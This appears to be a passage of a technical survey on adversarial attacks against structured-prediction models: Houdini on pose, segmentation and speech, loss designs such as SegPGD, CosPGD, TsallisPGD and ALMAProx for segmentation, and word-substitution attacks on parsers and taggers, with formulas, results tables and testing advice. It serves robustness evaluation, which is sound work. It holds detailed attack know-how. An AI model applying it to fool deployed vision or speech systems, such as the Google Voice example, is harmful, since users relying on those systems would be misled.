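With this substitution, Houdini is no longer a lower bound on the task loss. In the original "New York Times" example, the model's output is correct, so the task loss is zero. If the attacker sets ŷ to the all-location tagging, the score difference is 7 − 6 = 1 and Houdini is Φ(−1) × 3 = 0.48. This is below 3, the task loss if the model switched to that tagging, but above the current loss of zero. A tester should therefore report the metric on the decoded output rather than the value of Houdini.

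The substitute also determines how damaging an error the attack targets. For example, the second-best tagging of a long text may differ from the best in only one word. Loss-augmented inference would find a more damaging alternative, but it requires the search that Houdini was meant to avoid.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired output, keeps ŷ as the model's actual output and lowers the loss. Since Houdini is at least half the task loss, reducing Houdini to zero also reduces the task loss to zero, so the output matches the target under that metric.

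### Results on pose and segmentation

The pose experiments used an Hourglass network, then a leading design for single-person pose estimation, and 3,000 validation images from the MPII dataset. The researchers set ŷ to the highest-scoring position more than half a head size from the correct one. The attack therefore depended directly on the metric's threshold, which does not appear in the squared error.

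In their preprint, Cisse and colleagues say that Houdini reduced the share of correct joints to zero in about 100 iterations, while squared error had not done so after 300. In the published version, 100 iterations reduced the share from 89.4% to 0.57% with Houdini and to 24.12% with squared error. Many of the wrong poses still looked plausible, with left and right limbs swapped or joints combined from several people.

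For segmentation, the researchers attacked the Dilation10 network on the Cityscapes validation images and compared Houdini with the cross-entropy training loss. The next table gives the perturbation size as the root mean square change per pixel, so lower is better. "Halfway" means 50% correct joints for pose and a 50% drop in mIoU for segmentation. "End" means convergence or 300 iterations.

| Attack | Halfway, training loss | Halfway, Houdini | End, training loss | End, Houdini |
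|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini's clearest gain was in the untargeted pose attack, where squared error ended up using almost twice the perturbation and doing less damage. In segmentation, Houdini needed about 30% less perturbation to halve the mIoU, but it had no advantage by the end of the targeted attacks. The final segmentation figures are hard to interpret because the table in the paper by Cisse and colleagues omits the mIoU each attack reached. Two of the paper's anonymous reviewers saw little difference between the losses on the image tasks, and one of them singled out speech as the clear success.

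The training loss is also a fairly weak baseline, because it keeps rewarding the attack for pixels that are already wrong. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that Houdini does as much damage as Dense Adversary Generation with less visible changes. Dense Adversary Generation would be a stronger baseline, because it drops each pixel from its loss once that pixel is misclassified. However, the segmentation experiment compared Houdini only with the training loss, so it does not support this claim.

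### Results on speech

The speech model resembled DeepSpeech 2, a network that turns a spectrogram (a picture of how the frequencies in a recording change over time) into characters. Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 segments of the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. Without an attack, the model had a word error rate of 12% and a character error rate of 1.5%. They always used the phrase "forty two" as ŷ.

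| Budget ε | Word errors, CTC | Word errors, Houdini | Character errors, CTC | Character errors, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

At the smallest budget, Houdini raised the word error rate by 34.5 percentage points from the 12% baseline, while CTC raised it by 8. The resulting error rate under Houdini was 2.3 times the rate under CTC.

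The word error rate may not be the cause of this gain. The attack on the CTC loss only pushes the model away from the correct transcript. Houdini also pushes it towards "forty two", and the word error rate does not affect the direction of a sign step. Separating the two effects would require an attack that uses the same pair of transcripts without the word error rate, which the paper does not include.

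The character error rates look too low for the word error rates. If 96.1% of words are wrong and words average about five and a half characters including the space, one wrong character in each wrong word would give a character error rate of about 17%. A missing space can make two words wrong at once, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The ranking of the two attacks is more reliable than the absolute figures because it is the same under both measures.

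To check whether people could hear the perturbation, Cisse and colleagues played listeners the original and attacked versions of a clip, then repeated one and asked which it was. About 100 people took part, and each of the 100 clips had at least nine listeners. Listeners answered correctly 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the difference was not statistically significant, which is doubtful because the test produced at least 900 answers. If these were independent, guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time. Still, listeners found the task very hard. The researchers report this result for a budget of 0.05, so it does not show that the perturbations behind the 96.1% figure are inaudible.

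The probit loss, averaged over 20 noisy models, did more damage than Houdini at the same budget, with a character error rate of 5.97% against 4.50%. But listeners could identify every attacked clip. The noise in the weights seemed to add white noise to the sound.

Targeted attacks on speech worked less well. When the target transcript sounded very different from the original, the model made mistakes but did not output the target. Even with the similar-sounding target "a green thank saint frenzier", the model produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Later attacks obtained transcripts that matched the target exactly.

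The researchers also played attacked clips through an Android phone to Google Voice, whose gradients they could not access. It transcribed "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They show a few such examples but give no error rate, and Google Voice made mistakes on the original recordings too.

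## Making a segmentation network mislabel most of its pixels

Houdini treats a segmentation map as a single output, but a larger family of attacks keeps a separate loss at each pixel and changes how the pixels are weighted. PGD on the average cross-entropy concentrates on pixels that are already mislabeled, and the reweighting corrects this.

### Why PGD on cross-entropy stalls

The cross-entropy at a pixel is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit, so it can keep rising at a pixel that the network already mislabels.

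The gradient also favours such pixels. A softmax turns the class scores at a pixel into probabilities, and the derivative of −log p with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1. Its size, 1 − p, is close to zero where the network is confident and right, and close to one where it is confident and wrong. Croce and colleagues bound the gradient over all K class scores u:

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇ᵤL‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

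Both bounds rise as p falls.

Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.9 at one pixel, which it labels correctly, and p = 0.05 at another, which it labels wrongly. The gradient sizes are 0.1 and 0.95, so the pixel that is already wrong counts 9.5 times as much. If 90% of the pixels in an image resemble the first and 10% resemble the second, the wrong pixels supply slightly more than half the total (0.095 against 0.09). This is a rough guide because it assumes the scores at every pixel respond equally strongly to the input.

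Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observed that mislabeled pixels accounted for most of the loss during attacks on PSPNet, a common segmentation network. They therefore judge an attack's progress by the share of mislabeled pixels rather than by the loss.

Attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem because they have only one label to change. Targeted attacks on segmentation networks largely avoid it too. The attacker lowers −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability of the target class, and the gradient size 1 − pₜ shrinks as a pixel approaches its target. Results from Rony and colleagues fit this explanation. On Cityscapes, PGD with cross-entropy failed to make 99% of pixels wrong on at least half of the images, whatever the budget. With the same loss and number of steps, it produced a chosen street layout with a median perturbation of 3.49/255.

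### Leaving out the pixels that are already wrong

The simplest remedy is to drop each pixel from the loss once it is wrong. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did this in Dense Adversary Generation. For each image, the attack first draws a random rule that assigns a wrong class to every class, so that all dog pixels might get the target "train". It then repeats four steps:

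1. Find the active pixels, which are those the network still labels correctly.
2. Add up, over the active pixels only, the gradient of the assigned class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score.
3. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.
4. Add the result to the image.

With f(k, i) for the score of class k at pixel i, and tᵢ for the assigned wrong class, the sum in the second step is

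r = Σ over active i of [ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ, i) − ∇ₓ f(yᵢ, i) ]

A pixel leaves the active set as soon as the network gives it any wrong label, even if it is not the one the attack assigned. The attack stops when no active pixels remain or after 200 iterations. Because the loss is a difference of scores, not a logarithm of a probability, every active pixel has the same weight, however confident the network is.

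On Pascal VOC photographs, the attack reduced the mIoU of an early segmentation network from 65.49% to 4.09% and needed 54 iterations on average. In fewer than 1% of images, the network still labelled some target pixels correctly at the iteration limit. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mIoU was 65.47%, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise, not its size. They left background pixels out of the attack to keep the implementation simple, so the result gives little evidence of how easily an attacker can change the background.

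The same method works on object detectors, with candidate boxes in place of pixels. A detector may propose different boxes once the image changes, and it may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked about 3,000 candidate boxes per image instead of the usual 300, so that most new boxes would lie close to one they had attacked. The attack lowered one detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 69.14% to 5.92%.

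Dense Adversary Generation has no fixed budget. It keeps adding steps until it succeeds and never goes back to shrink the total. Croce and colleagues use the same idea within a budget, by applying a mask to the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ over the pixels that are still correct

The masked loss still weights each correctly classified pixel by 1 − p, so pixels that are close to flipping get more weight. A pixel with p = 0.55 counts 4.5 times as much as one with p = 0.9.

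A second version of the masked loss targets mIoU. The usual mIoU pools pixels over the whole test set, so an attacker who works on one image at a time cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. If TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives of a class, then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network gets right. It is a sum over pixels divided by N_y, the number of pixels in the class, so the attacker can approximate it by multiplying each pixel's masked loss by 1/N_y. N_y is counted in the training images to avoid using information from the test set. Since mIoU cannot exceed the average of these shares, an attack that drives the average down to 10% guarantees an mIoU of at most 10%.

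A mask that drops misclassified pixels from the loss does nothing to keep them wrong. A step that flips a pixel's neighbours can flip it back to the correct label. The pixel then re-enters the loss, and the cycle may repeat. Gu and colleagues found that an attack on the correct pixels alone worked poorly for this reason. Croce and colleagues also warn of oscillation, yet their masked loss was the best of five single attacks at lowering pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 tests. Their attack reduces its step size when progress stops, which may explain why the reversals did less harm.

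SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues propose, starts with a mask and gradually removes it:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ Lᵢ over correct pixels + λ/N · Σ Lᵢ over wrong pixels, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

Here Lᵢ is the cross-entropy at pixel i, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. λ rises linearly from 0 at the first step, when only correctly classified pixels count, to almost ½ at the last, when all pixels count nearly equally. Counting the misclassified pixels helps keep them misclassified. Two curved schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

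The protection against wrong pixels outweighing correct ones is brief. The correct pixel with p = 0.9 has weight 0.1(1 − λ), and the wrong pixel with p = 0.05 has weight 0.95λ. In a run of 100 steps, the wrong pixel outweighs the correct one again from step 21 onwards, and by step 51 it counts about three times as much.

### Weights that change smoothly

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that SegPGD's weights jump whenever a label flips, which can make the gradient fluctuate. They also point out that the schedule fades out the very weighting that makes the attack effective. Their attack multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the vector P of predicted probabilities and the correct label:

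w = p / ‖P‖

The weight is close to 1 where the network is confident and right, close to 0 where it is confident and wrong, and changes gradually in between. If all the remaining probability belongs to a single other class, the weight is 0.99 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.05.

An implementation of this formula should treat w as a constant when computing the gradient, because −w log p rises and then falls as p decreases. With two classes it peaks near p = 0.4, so an attack that also differentiates w would raise p again at the pixels it has already made most wrong.

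Agnihotri and colleagues tested CosPGD on DeepLabV3 with Pascal VOC images, limiting the perturbation to about 8/255. After 100 iterations, PGD had reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. The change in the gradient between steps grew during the SegPGD attack but stayed steady under CosPGD. CosPGD's smooth weight also suits networks that predict numbers instead of labels, where a pixel is never simply right or wrong. In targeted attacks on a network that estimates motion between video frames, CosPGD brought more pixels close to the target than PGD did.

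Croce and colleagues obtain a smooth weight by changing the loss itself. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions, here the network's prediction and the correct label. For a label with all its probability on one class, it simplifies to

L = log 2 + ½ [ p log p − (1 + p) log(1 + p) ]

The loss is 0 when the probability p of the correct class is 1, and it cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. Its gradient approaches zero as p does, so no pixel can dominate the attack by becoming more badly misclassified.

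The next table applies each weighting to the two example pixels and lists the gradient sizes for the correct class's score, with CosPGD's weight held constant. Only the ratio within a row matters, because PGD uses the sign of the gradient and Dense Adversary Generation rescales it.

| Loss | Correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Wrong pixel, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 1 | 0 |
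| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, step 51 of 100 | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.072 |

Under the Jensen-Shannon loss, the wrong pixel still counts about twice as much as the correct one. The loss gives a wrong pixel very little weight only when p is much smaller. At p = 0.001, for example, the gradient size is 0.003. The loss gives the most weight to pixels with p near 0.3, which are often close to changing label.

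### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues replace these fixed weightings with one that the attacker can adjust. Their attack, TsallisPGD, uses the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has a parameter q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is 1 − p, so the attack lowers the average probability of the correct class. For any q below 1, the loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − q).

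The derivative with respect to p is −p^(−q), which equals the cross-entropy derivative, −1/p, multiplied by p^(1−q). The gradient size for the correct class's score therefore changes from 1 − p to

p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

Matyasko and colleagues use this expression as a proxy for the full gradient because, apart from a constant, its square is the lower bound on the squared gradient. It gives the following values for the two example pixels.

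| q | Proxy | p = 0.9 | p = 0.05 | Highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − p | 0.100 | 0.950 | p → 0 |
| 0 | p(1 − p) | 0.090 | 0.048 | p = 1/2 |
| −1 | p²(1 − p) | 0.081 | 0.002 | p = 2/3 |

The wrong pixel counts 9.5 times as much as the correct one at q = 1. The correct pixel counts almost twice as much as the wrong one at q = 0 and 34 times as much at q = −1.

To find the peak, take the logarithm of the proxy, (1 − q) log p + log(1 − p), and set its derivative to zero:

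(1 − q)/p − 1/(1 − p) = 0

Multiplying out gives (1 − q)(1 − p) = p, and so

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The attacker can thus choose which pixels to concentrate on. At q = −2 the peak is at p = 0.75, where the network is fairly sure of the correct label.

No single value of q worked best everywhere. Matyasko and colleagues tried six values on networks trained on adversarial images. On a Pascal VOC model, q = 0.5 gave the lowest pixel accuracy at a budget of 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. A model trained on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, showed the same order. A small budget may be enough to flip only the pixels the network is already uncertain about, in which case effort on confident pixels is wasted. On the Cityscapes model, however, q = −2 worked best at the smallest budget.

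TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. It first focuses on pixels that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and it ends with ordinary cross-entropy, much as SegPGD ends by weighting all pixels equally. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates using separate validation images and kept it for every test.

### How the losses compare

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses on seven models with three budgets each, for a total of 21 settings. Every attack ran for 300 iterations with the same step rule and one random start, so only the loss differed. For each setting, they ranked the attacks from 1 (most damaging) to 6. The last two columns of the table show the pixel accuracy and mIoU of an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model under each attack at 12/255. Without an attack, these are 92.7% and 75.2%.

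| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Accuracy left | mIoU left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7% | 9.7% |

The evidence against plain cross-entropy is strong, since every alternative removed at least 14 more percentage points of accuracy on this model. The evidence for choosing TsallisPGD over the masked loss is much weaker. Ranks don't show the size of a difference, and the two losses are 0.8 points apart here. Many of the other gaps are a few tenths of a point, and a different random start might reverse them.

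TsallisPGD had the best or joint best result for accuracy in 16 settings and for mIoU in 13. The masked loss did best in the other five accuracy settings. On an adversarially trained Cityscapes model at 1/255, TsallisPGD came fourth, leaving 4.1% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for the masked loss. CosPGD did best in some of the mIoU settings, and SegPGD did best by a narrow margin in one on ADE20K.

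The developers of TsallisPGD, the winning attack, produced this ranking without testing a strong competitor, the class-balanced masked loss that Croce and colleagues designed for mIoU. Both papers report attacks on the same three adversarially trained models for Pascal VOC and ADE20K, with the same three budgets and 300 iterations. In seven of these nine settings, the balanced loss left a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD did. On the Pascal VOC model with a budget of 12/255, the mIoU was 6.7% under the balanced loss and 9.7% under TsallisPGD. Comparing results across the two papers is reasonable because their accuracies under the ordinary masked loss on these models agree to within 0.7 percentage points.

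### ALMAProx and the smallest perturbation

ALMAProx is the minimum-perturbation attack that Rony and colleagues designed to make 99% of the pixels wrong. Each labelled pixel becomes a constraint:

d = (score of the correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For each pixel, d is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The network mislabels the pixel when d is negative. If the correct class scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 2, then d = (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5. If an attack changes the three scores to 4.5, 5 and 2, then d = (4.5 − 5)/(5 − 2) = −0.17. The division makes d independent of the scale of the scores, so a network does not look more robust just because its scores are larger.

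The attack turns these constraints into penalties:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + Σ P(dᵢ, ρᵢ, μᵢ)

Each pixel has its own multiplier μ, which the attack adjusts as it runs, and a second parameter ρ, which controls the shape of the penalty:

P = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0

P = μd / (1 − max(1, ρ) · d) if d < 0

While a pixel is correct, its penalty grows faster than linearly in d. Once the pixel is wrong, the penalty levels off and cannot fall below −μ, so the attack gains little by making it more wrong. But the penalty does not disappear, as it would with a mask, so it still helps keep the pixel wrong.

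Two further adjustments fit the attack to its goal of mislabeling 99% of pixels. The attack gradually excludes the most resistant pixels, from none at the first iteration to 1% at the last, because their multipliers would otherwise keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation. It also raises a scaling factor shared by the constraints while fewer than 99% of pixels are mislabeled, and lowers the factor once that share is reached.

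The size of the perturbation needs separate treatment. ‖δ‖∞ depends only on the largest entry, so its gradient would shrink one pixel value at a time. ALMAProx uses a proximal step instead. After an ordinary gradient step on the penalties has produced a perturbation δ, it replaces δ with the vector v that solves

minimise ½ ‖v − δ‖² + λ ‖v‖∞

while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. In this formula λ is the step size. The solution clips all large entries to a common limit. For example, if δ has the entries 5, 4 and 1 and λ is 3, the limit is 3 and the result is 3, 3 and 1. The total amount removed, 2 + 1, equals λ. The attack finds the limit with a simple search that takes at most 29 rounds, which adds little to the running time.

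The following table gives the median perturbation size, multiplied by 255, that each attack needed to make a network mislabel 99% of pixels. A value of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images. DDC-AT is a network trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 255 | not tested |
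| PGD, loss based on d | 7.22 | 17.75 | not tested |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 5.69 | 6.30 | 16.99 |
| PDPGD, an earlier proximal attack | 0.73 | 1.06 | 43.61 |
| ALMAProx | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

In the Cityscapes test on DeepLabV3+, ALMAProx succeeded on every image with a perturbation smaller than 0.55/255. Rony and colleagues contrast this with an earlier evaluation in which segmentation models kept an mIoU of about 50% at 1/255. Comparing ALMAProx with PGD is somewhat unfair to PGD, which had only 40 steps at each of the 13 budgets it searched, while ALMAProx had 500 steps in one run. Even so, switching PGD's loss from cross-entropy to one based on d made a large difference with the same number of steps.

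These sizes measure how sensitive the network is, but an attacker may be unable to use such perturbations in practice. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that ALMAProx does not produce valid 8-bit images. An 8-bit image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding erases a change of 0.24. A tester who has to supply image files should round the perturbed image and measure the damage again.

ALMAProx doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so a tester should report the final size together with the share of wrong pixels, as in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. The attack is also slow. With 500 iterations, Rony and colleagues needed about 24 hours to attack their largest model on the Cityscapes validation set, or roughly three minutes per image.

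### Choosing the loss and the step rule

Masked cross-entropy is a good first choice for an untargeted attack at a fixed budget when the metric is pixel accuracy, because it is simple and comes close to the best results. TsallisPGD is worth adding, particularly for adversarially trained models. When the metric is mIoU, the class-balanced masked loss has performed best on such models. Plain cross-entropy remains reasonable for targeted attacks. ALMAProx is suited to finding the smallest budget that breaks an ordinary model, but the adapted fixed-budget attacks of Croce and colleagues work better for this on adversarially trained models.

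The step rule can matter as much as the loss. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck with every loss they tried. They modified APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size when progress stops, by shrinking the budget during the attack. With 300 iterations and a final budget of 8/255, the attack runs for 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. At each change, it projects the current perturbation onto the smaller budget and continues from there. On their adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, this worked better in almost every case than 300 iterations at a constant budget or three random starts of 100 iterations each.

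Two papers tested the same Pascal VOC model at 12/255 with 300 iterations. The pixel accuracy that remained, shown in the table, suggests how large the effect can be.

| Loss | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |

The first two rows agree almost exactly, while CosPGD differs by 22 percentage points. Matyasko and colleagues ran every loss with APGD and the shrinking budget. Croce and colleagues describe using these only with their own losses and apparently ran SegPGD and CosPGD in their original form. If so, much of the advantage they report over these two attacks comes from the step rule. This difference would also explain why CosPGD did less damage than SegPGD in all 18 of their settings but ranks better on average in the later comparison.

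### How many iterations to run

The number of attack iterations can determine which of two models appears more robust. Gu and colleagues used ordinary PGD at 8/255 on Cityscapes to attack two versions of PSPNet, one trained against three-step attacks and the other against seven-step attacks. The table gives their mIoU under attack.

| Training attack | No attack | 10 iterations | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
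| Three steps | 71.28% | 28.79% | 17.3% | 9.29% | 3.95% |
| Seven steps | 69.85% | 26.00% | 24.75% | 23.86% | 22.8% |

After 10 iterations, the first model looks slightly more robust. After 100, it has lost nearly all its accuracy, while the second model's accuracy has barely changed since the tenth iteration. An attack with a better loss can rank the models correctly in fewer iterations. Agnihotri and colleagues found that PSPNet scored above DeepLabV3 after three iterations of SegPGD but below it from five onwards, whereas under CosPGD it was already below after three.

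A budget of 300 iterations is a sensible default for a final evaluation. Croce and colleagues also tried 500 and judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation. Shorter runs are useful for finding errors in the code. A tester who lacks the compute for 300 iterations on every image should at least run the attack for longer on a sample of them and report how much the result changes.

### Signs that an attack has stalled

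The clearest sign of a stalled attack is a loss that keeps rising while the share of wrong pixels stays the same. A tester should record both at every iteration, along with the number of pixels that have returned to their correct label. If many pixels flip back and forth, the step is probably too large or the mask too strict. A smaller step, or a smooth weight instead of the mask, may help.

The predicted maps can reveal a different failure, in which part of the image keeps its correct label. In an example from Agnihotri and colleagues, after 40 iterations PGD and SegPGD had relabelled most of an image as a class that really was present in one part of it, so that part was still correct. CosPGD changed that part to a third class. If the part left correct is small, the IoU of its class reveals it better than pixel accuracy does.

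Testers can also check an attack by comparing its results at different perturbation budgets. Any perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attack that does less damage at 8/255 has missed a more damaging perturbation. Starting the 8/255 attack from the perturbation found at 4/255 guarantees at least the same damage, provided the software keeps the best perturbation found.

If accuracy stops falling at the chosen budget, the tester should try a much larger one. When Croce and colleagues did this with their stalled attacks, accuracy eventually dropped to zero. They concluded that the gradients were sound and the search was at fault, which led them to the shrinking budget. If accuracy stays high even when the budget lets the attacker replace most of the image, the gradients are suspect. They may be failing to guide attacks toward inputs that fool the model, a problem known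 as gradient masking, and more iterations of the same attack are unlikely to help.

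## Attacking taggers and parsers of text

Words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, so a reader may notice an edit or find it ungrammatical. If the edit also changes the correct tags or parse tree, a change in the model's output is not an error.

Gradients are less useful for text than for images, because the real word nearest to a shifted word vector may do much less damage than the gradient predicts. Attacks can instead search for word replacements, but there are many to consider. With 50 possible replacements per word, a 20-word sentence has 1,000 single-word edits and about 142 million ways to replace three words. Many attacks therefore rank the words by their influence on the output and try replacements in that order. To keep the text fluent, they often limit its perplexity, which is low when a language model gives the sentence a high probability.

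### When the correct output changes

Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with "I am a writer", which becomes "I fire a writer" when the attacker replaces the verb. The next table lists the correct head of each word. Its two middle columns follow different conventions for sentences with "to be".

| Word | "I am a writer", noun as root | "I am a writer", verb as root | "I fire a writer" |
|---|---|---|---|
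| I | writer | am | fire |
| am / fire | writer | root | root |
| a | writer | writer | writer |
| writer | root | am | fire |

Under the first convention, three of the four heads change. A parser that analyses the new sentence perfectly would therefore score 25% against the old tree, and a careless tester would record a successful attack. Under the second convention, all four heads stay the same, except that the verb itself is new. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, used the second convention, while Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, call the first more typical. The annotation rules can thus determine whether an edit changes the correct tree.

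Replacing a word with another of the same part of speech can still change the correct parse. In "She ate pasta with chopsticks", the word "with" depends on "ate". If the attacker replaces "chopsticks" with "mushrooms", another plural noun, "with" depends on "pasta" instead. In named entity recognition, changing a single letter can change the correct label, as when the location "Iran" becomes the person "Ivan".

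An edit must preserve different properties of a sentence depending on the task. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) studies models that translate sentences into logical formulas, and it requires edited sentences to keep exactly the same meaning. For dependency parsing, an edit only has to preserve the sentence's grammatical structure, so it may replace "cat" with "dog". For entity tagging, it has to preserve the boundaries and types of the entities, so it may replace one city with another.

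### How often it changes

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *SHARP*, compared how often replacing words changes the correct output in structured prediction and in classification. They attacked a dependency parser and a sentiment classifier by replacing the same proportion of words, then asked annotators to label the edited sentences. The correct tree had changed in about 80% of the parser's examples, and the correct sentiment in about 20% of the classifier's.

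The comparison does not isolate the effect of the task, because it used the gradient sign method, applied to word vectors, against the parser and a word-substitution attack called PWWS against the classifier. The two sets of examples had similar perplexity (142 and 144) and similar overlap with the original text, but neither measure shows whether the attacks preserved the grammar. The paper does not state how many sentences the annotators labelled.

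A tree also has more ways to change than a sentiment label. If every word in a 20-word sentence had an independent 7.7% chance of getting a new head, 80% of the trees would change. The rate is much lower when the attacker chooses replacements more carefully. In human checks by Zheng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, 15% to 25% of edited sentences had a new tree. The 80% figure therefore describes one crude attack and should not serve as a general rate for structured prediction.

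### Reference models in place of the correct answer

Han and colleagues estimate the new correct output by running two other models for the same task on the edited sentence. If these reference models produce the same output and the model under attack (the victim) produces a different one, the victim is probably wrong.

Write V for the victim's output, R₁ and R₂ for the outputs of the references, and sim for the share of words on which two outputs agree. The score for an edited sentence is

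s = sim(R₁, R₂) − sim(V, R₁) − sim(V, R₂)

Han and colleagues describe the function in this formula as a difference between trees, but the signs make sense only if it measures similarity. If all three models agree completely, the score is −1. If the two references agree completely and the victim matches each of them on 60% of the words, the score rises to −0.2. A sentence that confuses all three models equally, with 60% agreement in every pair, scores only −0.6.

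The edited sentences come from a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads one sentence and writes another. It first learns to reconstruct sentences from partly masked internal states, so that it starts out by nearly copying its input. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward sentences more likely. The reward adds three terms:

reward = s − 0.001 · perplexity + 100 · similarity in meaning

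The similarity comes from BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of the two sentences. These weights are for parsing; for tagging, the last one is 30. A perplexity of 174 subtracts 0.17 points, and a drop of 0.01 in similarity subtracts a full point. The attacker needs only the victim's outputs during training and no access to the victim afterwards.

For parsing, the victim was the deep biaffine parser, which scores every possible head of every word, and the references were parsers of two other designs. All three were trained on the Penn Treebank, English text with hand-made parse trees. The references have to differ from the victim and from each other, or they will make the same mistakes. Annotators found errors in 11.4% of the words in the edited sentences when Han and colleagues used three copies of the biaffine parser that differed only in their random seed, and in 18.3% when they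 used three different designs.

### Two ways to count the same errors

Zhang and colleagues found a problem in how Han and colleagues counted errors. The earlier study counted a word as wrong unless all three models agreed on it, so the victim was charged with an error whenever the two references disagreed with each other. Suppose the references agree on 85 of 100 words and the victim matches them on 80 of those. The original method gives an error rate of 20%. Zhang and colleagues count only the words on which the references agree, which gives 5 errors in 85 words, or 5.9%.

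The recount greatly lowers the rates given earlier for these attacks.

| Model and method | Wrong words, before → after | Sentences with an error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Parser, original count | 4.6% → 24.1% | 40.7% → 89.0% |
| Parser, recount | 1.7% → 5.6% | 21.0% → 53.8% |
| Tagger, original count | 3.2% → 14.5% | 45.7% → 89.0% |
| Tagger, recount | 0.7% → 2.3% | 12.9% → 23.2% |

In the recount, the attack on the parser breaks more than twice as many sentences as the attack on the tagger.

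The recount has its own bias, because words on which two parsers agree tend to be easy. Human checks suggest that the recount is too low. Han and colleagues had volunteers with training in linguistics examine 50 edited sentences for each task. The volunteers found parser errors in 18.3% of words and 72% of sentences, and tagger errors in 8.1% of words and 52% of sentences. Those who checked the parser could see the references' answers, which may have influenced them. With only 50 sentences, the 72% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 83%.

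### What retraining gained

Han and colleagues added 2,000 adversarial sentences to the parser's training data, using the tree on which the reference parsers agreed as the correct answer. The parser's attachment score on ordinary test sentences rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding 2,000 ordinary news sentences on which the reference parsers agreed raised it to 95.51%, so more data alone may explain part of the gain. The advantage of adversarial over ordinary sentences persisted across five training runs, with a p-value of 0.024. For the tagger, adding 1,000 adversarial sentences raised accuracy from 97.55% to 97.68%.

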